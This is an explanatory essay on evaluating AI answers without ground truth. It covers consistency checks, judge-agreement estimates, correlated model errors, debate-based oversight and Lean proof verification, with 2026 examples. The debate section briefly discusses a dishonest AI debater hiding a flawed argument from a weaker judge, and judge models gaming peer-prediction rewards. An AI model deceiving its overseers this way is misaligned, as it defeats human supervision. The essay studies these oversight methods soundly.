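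### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win the cup without surviving the group stage, so these forecasts contradict each other. To measure the contradiction, imagine the model has to bet at its own odds. A ticket on an event pays 1 if the event happens, and the model will buy or sell any ticket at a price equal to its stated probability.

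1. A bettor buys a "survives" ticket from the model for 0.40.
2. She sells the model a "wins the cup" ticket for 0.50, which leaves her with 0.10.
3. If the team goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays and she keeps the 0.10.
4. If the team wins the cup, she collects 1 on her ticket, pays 1 on the model's, and again keeps 0.10.
5. If the team survives the group stage but doesn't win the cup, she collects 1, pays nothing and ends up with 1.10.

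She gains at least 0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a bettor can construct one exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

The sure profit also puts a lower limit on the model's error. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures this profit per unit staked. The bettor staked one unit on each of two tickets, so her profit is 0.05 per unit, which means that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by 5 percentage points or more. If the correct probability of each event were 45%, both forecasts would be off by 5 points, and any other consistent pair of probabilities would put at least one forecast further off. The check sets no upper limit, because both forecasts could be much further from the truth.

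### Blunders by a chess program that beats everyone

Fluri and colleagues tried consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Anyone can see whether it wins a game, but people can't reliably grade its evaluation of a difficult position. Each evaluation is a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions at random, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation for each position. This difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. If two evaluations of the same position differ by more than 0.5, at least one must be off by more than 0.25.

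Positions without pawns are rare in serious play, so the researchers also took 400,000 positions from a database of real games and swapped the two players' roles. Leela's evaluations of the original and swapped positions differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. The researchers also checked whether Leela's evaluation stayed about the same after its recommended move, since the best move shouldn't change a position's value much. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, but at zero after its own recommended move, which let White force checkmate.

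Random sampling finds few failures of this size, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions and keeps those with the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many. With one setting of Leela, the share of positions with differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to 0.09%. The share with differences above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%, because the algorithm selects for extreme cases. An evaluator should use this kind of search to learn how bad a model's mistakes can get, but she still needs a random sample to learn how often users will encounter them.

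Leela's games support the claim that it plays better than people, despite its blunders. But the blunders refute the stronger claim that people can trust its evaluation of every position.

Consistency checks can reveal errors even where people disagree about the correct answer. For example, people with different views on bail can agree that a worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get it. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model had refused bail but granted it when the record was worse.

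### Are consistent models more accurate?

An evaluator would like to use consistency to predict which model's answers will turn out to be right. She can test whether this works by comparing models' consistency and accuracy on forecasts whose outcomes are already known. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

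*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to a range of models. The most informative one tested whether a model's probability for A, multiplied by its probability for B if A happens, equalled its probability for both. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, so more consistent models tended to be more accurate. On questions based on news articles, the correlation was 0.71. A simpler check, that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second.

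With ten checks, two sets of questions and two ways of measuring violations, the researchers had 40 correlations, and we'd expect the highest to be partly luck. But the conditional check's correlations were between 0.69 and 0.92 in all four combinations of question set and measure, so luck probably isn't the main explanation. A more serious problem is that better models tend to be better at everything, so the correlations may partly reflect general ability. When the researchers combined all ten checks, the betting measure's correlations with the Brier score were 0.62 and 0.49 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on MMLU's exam questions. The second measure of violations did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.

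Andrews and Sarkar later found an even closer relation between consistency and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, using a separate session for each question so that a model couldn't fit its answer to earlier ones. (*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within a single chat as a weaker requirement.) The sure profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts averaged 0.002 per unit staked for the most consistent model and 0.199 for the least consistent, whose worst forecasts were therefore wrong by at least 20 points on average. The models' rankings on consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.91. However, the models were close in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs differed clearly.

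A model's answers can be entirely consistent with each other and still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes several of their consistency checks.

So making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Suppose an evaluator corrects the football forecasts by moving both to 45%, the nearest consistent pair. The sum of the squared errors will fall whatever happens, because any real outcome is consistent. But the improvement can be tiny. If the team wins the cup, the sum falls only from 0.610 to 0.605, and the forecast for winning the cup gets worse, dropping from 50% to 45%.

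*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of repair on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. The repair removed every measured contradiction and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A small model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning left 10% to 18% of the inconsistency in place but improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%, so most of the useful information was in the reasoning, and the contradictions showed where to look for it. A language model without this training removed all the contradictions but made the score 4% worse.

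A developer can also overfit to a consistency check. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, serious contradictions between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Evaluators should therefore keep some checks secret from developers, as they would a holdout set.

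In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write something with a particular property, such as a correct answer with an incomplete explanation, and later asked each model whether its own text had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed.

This comparison of only ten models doesn't establish a general law, and much of the relation depended on the test with incomplete explanations. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on it. A model that approves of everything it reads will also agree with itself on many of these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from a consistent grasp of the concepts.

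### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Unlike consistency checks, agreement between judges can be used to estimate accuracy, but this requires a stronger assumption. Suppose three judges mark the same 1,000 proofs as sound or flawed, and nobody knows which marks are right. Assume that each judge is as accurate on sound proofs as on flawed ones, and that the judges' errors are independent.

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The formula becomes simpler if we replace each accuracy with c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one:

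2 × agreement − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of the proofs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

1. The formula gives c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24.
2. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8.
3. It follows that c₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4.
4. Converting back with a = (1 + c) / 2 gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

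The evaluator has estimated all three accuracies without any labels, but less precisely than she could have with an answer key. With 1,000 proofs, the standard error of the 90% estimate is about 2.5 percentage points instead of about 1.

However, c₁ could also be −0.8, which has the same square. The accuracies would then be 10%, 20% and 30%, and the judges would agree exactly as often. Agreement rates therefore can't distinguish these two cases, which are the two worlds of the impossibility argument. The evaluator has to assume that the judges do better than chance, which is usually reasonable for competent judges but less so when the questions are designed to mislead them.

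### When the judges fail together

The assumption of independent errors is much harder to defend. Suppose a fifth of the proofs contain a subtle flaw that all three judges miss, and the judges behave as before on the rest. They all agree on the flawed proofs, so their agreement rates rise to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%. The formula then gives c₁² = 0.584 × 0.456 / 0.392 ≈ 0.68, which puts the first judge's estimated accuracy at 91%, although her true accuracy has fallen to 0.8 × 90%, or 72%.

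Suppose instead that the shared fifth is so easy that all three judges get it right. The agreement rates and the estimates are the same.

| Judge | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy if all fail on the shared fifth | True accuracy if all succeed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Second | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Third | 78% | 56% | 76% |

The estimates are nearly right if the shared items are easy and about 20 points too high if they are traps. The evaluator can't determine which is true from the judges' agreement rates.

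### Doctors without a perfect test

Medical researchers have used similar methods for decades because they often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining the opinions of several doctors, and researchers now also use it to combine answers from online workers. The method allows a judge to be more accurate on some types of case than on others. For example, a referee might miss half of all flawed proofs but rarely reject a sound one.

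1. Take the majority's answer on each item as a first guess at the correct one.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each judge makes each type of error.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer, which gives the more accurate judges more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose half the proofs are sound and the judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If the first judge calls a proof sound and the other two call it flawed, the odds that it is sound are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96 to 1, so the most accurate judge's verdict counts almost as much as the other two combined.

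Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates without ground truth if researchers give both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each person has one of four possible pairs of results, and the four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, which matches the number of unknowns: the rate of disease in each population and two error rates for each test.

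Hui and Walter's method works only if each test is equally accurate in both populations and the tests' errors are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis that detect a reaction to the same substance, so someone who reacts to it because of an earlier vaccination could get a false positive on both. The equal-accuracy condition could fail when an evaluator gives two judges a set of textbook exercises and a set of research results, because the judges may be less reliable on the research.

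### Paying judges to agree

The methods so far take the judges' answers as given. *Peer prediction* tries to improve the answers by rewarding each judge according to how her answers relate to those of other judges. If the reward depended only on agreement, judges could earn it by all saying "sound" every time. One solution, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013, is to reward two judges for agreeing on the same item, but subtract how often they give the same answer on different items.

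Two judges who always say "sound" agree 100% of the time, whether they judge the same proof or different ones, so they score zero. Suppose instead that two honest judges are right 90% and 80% of the time, and half the proofs are sound. They agree 74% of the time on the same proof and 50% of the time on different ones, so they score the difference, 24 points.

But two judges who ignore the mathematics and approve the longer half of the proofs would agree 100% of the time on the same proof and 50% on different ones. They would score 50 points, more than twice as much as the honest pair. Peer prediction discourages judges from giving the same answer to everything, but it can't prevent them from using the same irrelevant standard. Two language models with similar training may do so without colluding.

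### How often judges share errors

Engineers first tested the independence assumption on human programmers. Some had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Programmers who work separately can still struggle with the same difficult parts of a problem.

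Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

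Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. But on the larger leaderboard, when average models from different companies and with different designs both got a question wrong, they still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. An evaluator who uses a judge model from another company therefore gets only slightly more independence. More accurate models also shared more errors, which makes it less likely that better judges will solve the problem.

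The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are far more tempting than others, so even unrelated judges would often choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as making the same error. This could also explain part of the rise among accurate models, since such mistakes make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

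*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline for judging whether two models match unusually often. It estimates the baseline from how often all the other models' wrong answers to each question coincide. If most models choose the same tempting wrong option, the baseline rises, and only matches beyond it count as a special similarity between the pair. But a tempting wrong option can still mislead a majority vote, whatever makes it tempting.

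A majority vote may add little when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark and found that those that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but an evaluator without an answer key wouldn't have known which model to believe. By comparison, if 15 judges were each right only 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

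Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks answers as correct when they repeat its own mistakes. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. This underrating matters most for claims about new capabilities, where the model under test may well be more accurate than the judge.

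### When a model agrees with itself

Evaluators who have only one model often ask it the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. It asked each question in its original form and in three variants, such as a rewording, a reordering of the options or a translation, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8.

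Consistency was still informative. About 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones. But about 93% of the correct answers were consistent and so were 60% of the wrong ones, so consistency is weak evidence that an answer is correct, multiplying the odds by only 1.5. Inconsistency is much stronger evidence of an error, since it divides the odds that an answer is correct by about 5.3.

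Zhang and colleagues also report that the share of answers that were consistent but wrong barely changed when they raised the threshold for consistency. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any threshold from 0.6 upwards selects much the same answers. With four answers, their formula gives about 0.59 if three match and 1 if all four match, with nothing in between.

The two models shared 159 consistent errors on the 4,264 items that both had answered, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. The same question can appear in this set up to ten times, once for each type of change, so the paper's significance test understates the uncertainty. But a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and asking a second model would have missed many of the first one's consistent errors.

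### Detecting dependence between judges

An evaluator can measure the dependence between judges' errors by testing the judges on some items with known answers. In the example where three judges fail together on a fifth of the proofs, the first two have error rates of 28% and 36%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10% of the items, or 50 out of 500, but here both would be wrong on about 108. The evaluator would easily notice the difference, unless she wrote the test items herself and has the same blind spot as the judges.

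Without known answers, the evaluator can test the assumption that the judges' errors are independent by adding a fourth judge. Three judges give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so the formula nearly always produces an answer, whether or not the assumption holds. Four judges give six agreement rates and only four unknowns. If the errors are independent, c₁c₂ × c₃c₄ must equal c₁c₃ × c₂c₄, and the evaluator can calculate both sides from the agreement rates.

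This test can be very weak. Suppose the fourth judge is right on 75% of the ordinary proofs and misses the same difficult fifth as the others. The two sides are then 0.210 and 0.201, and the evaluator would need about 14,000 proofs before a gap that small was twice its standard error. If all four judges were equally accurate, the two sides would be equal and she would learn nothing from these rates. Even with a clear gap, she couldn't tell whether the judges share failures or successes.

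She can learn more by labeling a few of the proofs on which the judges agree. In the three-judge example, all three agree on about 61% of the proofs. About a third of those unanimous verdicts are wrong if the shared fifth is a trap, but fewer than 1% are wrong if it is easy. Suppose she picks ten unanimous verdicts at random and checks them by a method that doesn't depend on the judges. If the shared fifth is a trap, the chance that all ten are right is only about 2%.

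Evaluators tend to check the items where judges disagree, because those look doubtful. That helps settle the disputed items, but it can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. If evaluators can't check any unanimous verdicts, they should report that the first judge's votes are compatible with both 72% and 92% accuracy.

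## Searching for errors and checking proofs

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still recognise that it is wrong once another person points out the mistake. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 map units long. Anyone with the data could check that length by adding up the distances. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), proving that no shorter route exists took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years' work by one computer. If a shorter route had existed, a single example would have been enough to refute the claim that Helsgaun's was the shortest, and it would have been easy to check.

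A *witness of error* is a specific, checkable demonstration that an answer is wrong. It could be a shorter route than the one claimed to be shortest, a counterexample to a step in a proof, a test that a program fails, or a plus sign that should be a minus. Someone can check it without understanding the rest of the answer. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of one sign error, and confirming that error took far less work than certifying any of the three would have.

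The answer may be wrong even if nobody finds a witness, but an evaluator can sometimes establish how wrong it could be. By June 2003, researchers had proved that no route through the Swedish places could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's route was at most 69 units too long, less than a hundredth of one percent. It's worth asking for a bound like this when a model's answer is supposed to be the best schedule or the cheapest design.

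### A benchmark with no answer key

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models using a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. An answer counts as correct if, within fixed limits on effort, no critic can find an error that a judge upholds. The models write both the questions and the answers.

1. **Question filter.** One model writes a question and answers it. All the other models look for errors in that answer, or try to show that the question is ambiguous or contradictory. A single upheld objection removes the question.
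2. **Answer.** Another model attempts the question, and loses if it gives up.
3. **Critique.** The model that wrote the question either accepts the answer or objects to something specific. It can also object that the answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it.
4. **Adjudication.** The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide, looking only at the disputed point. If they can't decide, the result doesn't count.
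5. **Ranking.** A statistical model turns the wins and losses into scores.

The ranking step gives each model an answering strength, β, and each question a difficulty, θ. The chance that the model's answer survives is

1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its strength equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its strength is 2 units higher. The evaluator fits the strengths and difficulties to the results, so nobody has to say in advance which questions are hard. Each model also gets a second score for how often the other models fail the questions it writes.

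Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models attempted each question, producing 2,464 answers. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and spent about 90 hours on the disputed points.

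The models' scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Scores based on some of the questions predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for a baseline that ignored which models were involved.

The correlations are less impressive than they look because the eight models fall into three obvious tiers: four leading models, three older or smaller ones, and GPT-3.5. Suppose the ordinary benchmarks have the same tiers, and a method puts every model in the right tier but orders the models within each tier at random. The squared differences in rank would then add up to 14 on average, and the rank correlation would average 1 − 6 × 14 / (8 × 63), or 0.83. So the experiment shows that the method can separate models that are far apart, but it is little evidence that the method can rank close competitors, which is what people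 usually want from a new benchmark.

### Surviving which critics?

Marro and colleagues say that an answer that survives its critics may still fail against better ones. This matters most in the third step, where the only critic is the model that wrote the question. If that model is GPT-3.5, surviving its criticism is very little evidence that the answer is correct.

Marro and colleagues also looked for surviving answers that contradicted each other, since at least one answer in such a pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question (4.2%) were contradictory. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They think this means the method misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be true, but stronger models also tend to make the same mistakes, which this check can't detect because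 identical answers don't contradict each other.

The validation relies on benchmarks with answer keys, so it can't show how well the method works on questions too hard for people to grade. A question also enters the benchmark only if the model that wrote it can answer it, so the benchmark never includes problems that no model can solve. The method can compare models that people can no longer grade, but it can't establish that one of them has solved an open problem.

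A model can also lose because nobody can follow its reasoning. One of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would imply that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has worked towards a proof for many years, thinks the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The paper comes with a Lean proof, so it is probably correct, but under this benchmark's rules a critic could well have beaten it by objecting that it was obscure. The answering score therefore measures clarity as well as correctness. That's reasonable if people have to use the answers, but it could understate the ability of a model that is much more capable than its judges.

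### Debates with weaker judges

The adjudication step is a small version of *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because the honest system can point to the weakest step in the other's argument. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59% with random pixels and 89% when two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels.

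In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models that had read a story, with judges who hadn't. After a debate, model judges weaker than the debaters answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could rely on.

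Those judges were missing a document, but the usual obstacle to checking an unsolved problem is a lack of ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in the same year. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as with mathematics questions, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

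Debate may fail if a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but have no specific error to show the judge. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different format to deal with this. One side breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other states how probable each of them is, without having to find the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can win this game with a reasonable amount of computation if the argument doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in those probabilities. Real arguments may not meet that condition.

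Marro and colleagues got more encouraging results with weak judges. When they replaced the human judges with a single model, the rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with those based on human verdicts, even when the model was GPT-3.5. Their judges had an easier job than Kenton's, because they decided whether one particular objection was right, not which answer was right. The eight models being ranked also differed so much in ability that they would stay in roughly the same order even if a judge got quite a few verdicts wrong, so the rankings don't show that GPT-3.5 can be trusted with a single important dispute.

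### Estimating the errors nobody found

If two people search for errors separately, an evaluator can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors they both missed. The mathematician George Pólya described the method for proofreaders in 1976, and biologists use it to estimate fish populations.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a long technical report, another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists.

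1. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors.
2. Her 15 errors should therefore be about half of the total, which makes the total 30.
3. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors.
4. About 5 errors probably remain.

With counts this small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

This assumes that all the errors are equally easy to find and that the reviewers find them independently. Suppose the report has 60 errors. Twenty are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 40 are subtle, and the chance is 10%. Each reviewer will find about 22 errors, with about 17 on both lists, and the estimated total will be about 29. The evaluator will conclude that only one or two errors remain when more than 30 do.

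The estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer could notice, so it is too low whenever the reviewers share a blind spot. It can also be too high, for example if one reviewer checks the algebra and the other checks the data, because their lists of errors will barely overlap.

The method also doesn't work if neither reviewer finds an error, since the proof could be correct or both reviewers could have missed its errors. The evaluator then needs planted errors or a different kind of check.

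### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker can certify that an argument has no gaps, which a search for errors can't do. In Lean, a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it.

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Claims that come with a Lean proof will therefore be common, and evaluators need to know what to ask about them.

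Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions.

1. **Does the formal statement match the claim?** Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean with numbers that include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean would accept it as a statement.
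2. **Does the code compile?** To find out for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A large collection of files could prove something that only looks the same.
4. **Is the proof valid?** The kernel could have a bug, or the code could assume an extra axiom that does the difficult work.

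The clearest case in which all four answers were yes is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of 17 million lines that he had produced with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement.

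For the last question, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Programmers who work separately sometimes make the same mistakes, but two of the checkers also came with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem.

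The first question can be much harder. The start-up Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large branch of algebra. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that someone must understand to know what the theorem says. It reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them all, and argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This argument is sensible, because a badly defined group would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable. But it can't detect a mistake in the definitions that makes the theorem easier to prove.

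### What the Lean code covers

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show why someone has to read the Lean statement. Xena found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that has been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

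Suppose that Lean code proves a main theorem whenever it states the theorem correctly, and that any other manuscript has the 80% chance of being sound assumed earlier. A reader who knows only that a manuscript comes with Lean code should put the chance that its main theorem is right at 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.80, or about 97%. After reading the formal statement, she should raise that figure to nearly 100% if the statement matches the theorem, or lower it to 80% if it doesn't.

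Whether OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem depends on how the problem is stated. The model proved that a fluid's motion can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the prize problem allows such a force, so the result can count as a solution. But it doesn't show that the motion can break down without an outside force, which many people would take "solving Navier–Stokes" to mean. The Cambridge team also found that the Lean code doesn't follow the paper's argument, so the code supports the theorem but doesn't show that the argument is right.

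### New, and by whom?

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new. It would have accepted correct formal versions of all ten old solutions that GPT-5 found for Erdős problems. An evaluator still has to search the literature, though an overlooked solution is less likely for a more famous problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

A Lean proof also doesn't show how much people contributed, because the code would be the same whoever had the ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested a key step that he found astonishing. The letter supports the claim that an expert working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but not that Claude could have done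 so from the problem statement alone. It is also the recollection of one person, who works for the company that makes Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work produced more than 250,000 pages. These would be better evidence of who did what if Anthropic released them.

A proof may be certified even if no one understands it. Alpöge admitted publishing before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

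### The exponential time hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the goal is to determine whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on".

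Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were already known, but they all took 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some c above zero, no algorithm can solve the hardest puzzles in fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps. Hundreds of papers have used this hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard.

To refute it, someone needs an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so that the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's paper as roughly

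n × log log n / √(log n).

The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker version. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, its exponent is roughly

n × (log log n)² / √(log n).

Both formulas leave out a constant factor. If we set it to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, we can divide each exponent by n and compare the result with 1, the value for trying every setting.

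| Number of switches, n | Exponent ÷ n in the paper | Exponent ÷ n in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1 | 4 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Both columns eventually shrink towards zero, so either bound would refute the hypothesis. But on these assumptions, the Lean version isn't guaranteed to beat trying every setting until the number of switches has almost 20,000 digits, so this result gives no reason to expect faster software. A Lean proof supports the claim that the hypothesis is false, but the faster running time depends on the written paper.

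Popular AI reports that in late October reviewers still had to establish whether the formal statement describes ordinary 3-SAT, whether it defines running time correctly, and whether independent checkers could reproduce the proof. The definition of running time is an obvious place for a mistake. If it failed to count some time-consuming operation, Lean could have checked a true theorem unrelated to the hypothesis.

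A faulty definition in OpenAI's Lean code is less likely to matter now that Anthropic has also announced a result. NDTV reports that both companies published a proof in ordinary language and another in Lean, so Anthropic's code would need a corresponding fault. But the two results aren't fully independent, because Anthropic released its paper after OpenAI's, and knowing that a hypothesis is false makes it easier to look for a refutation.

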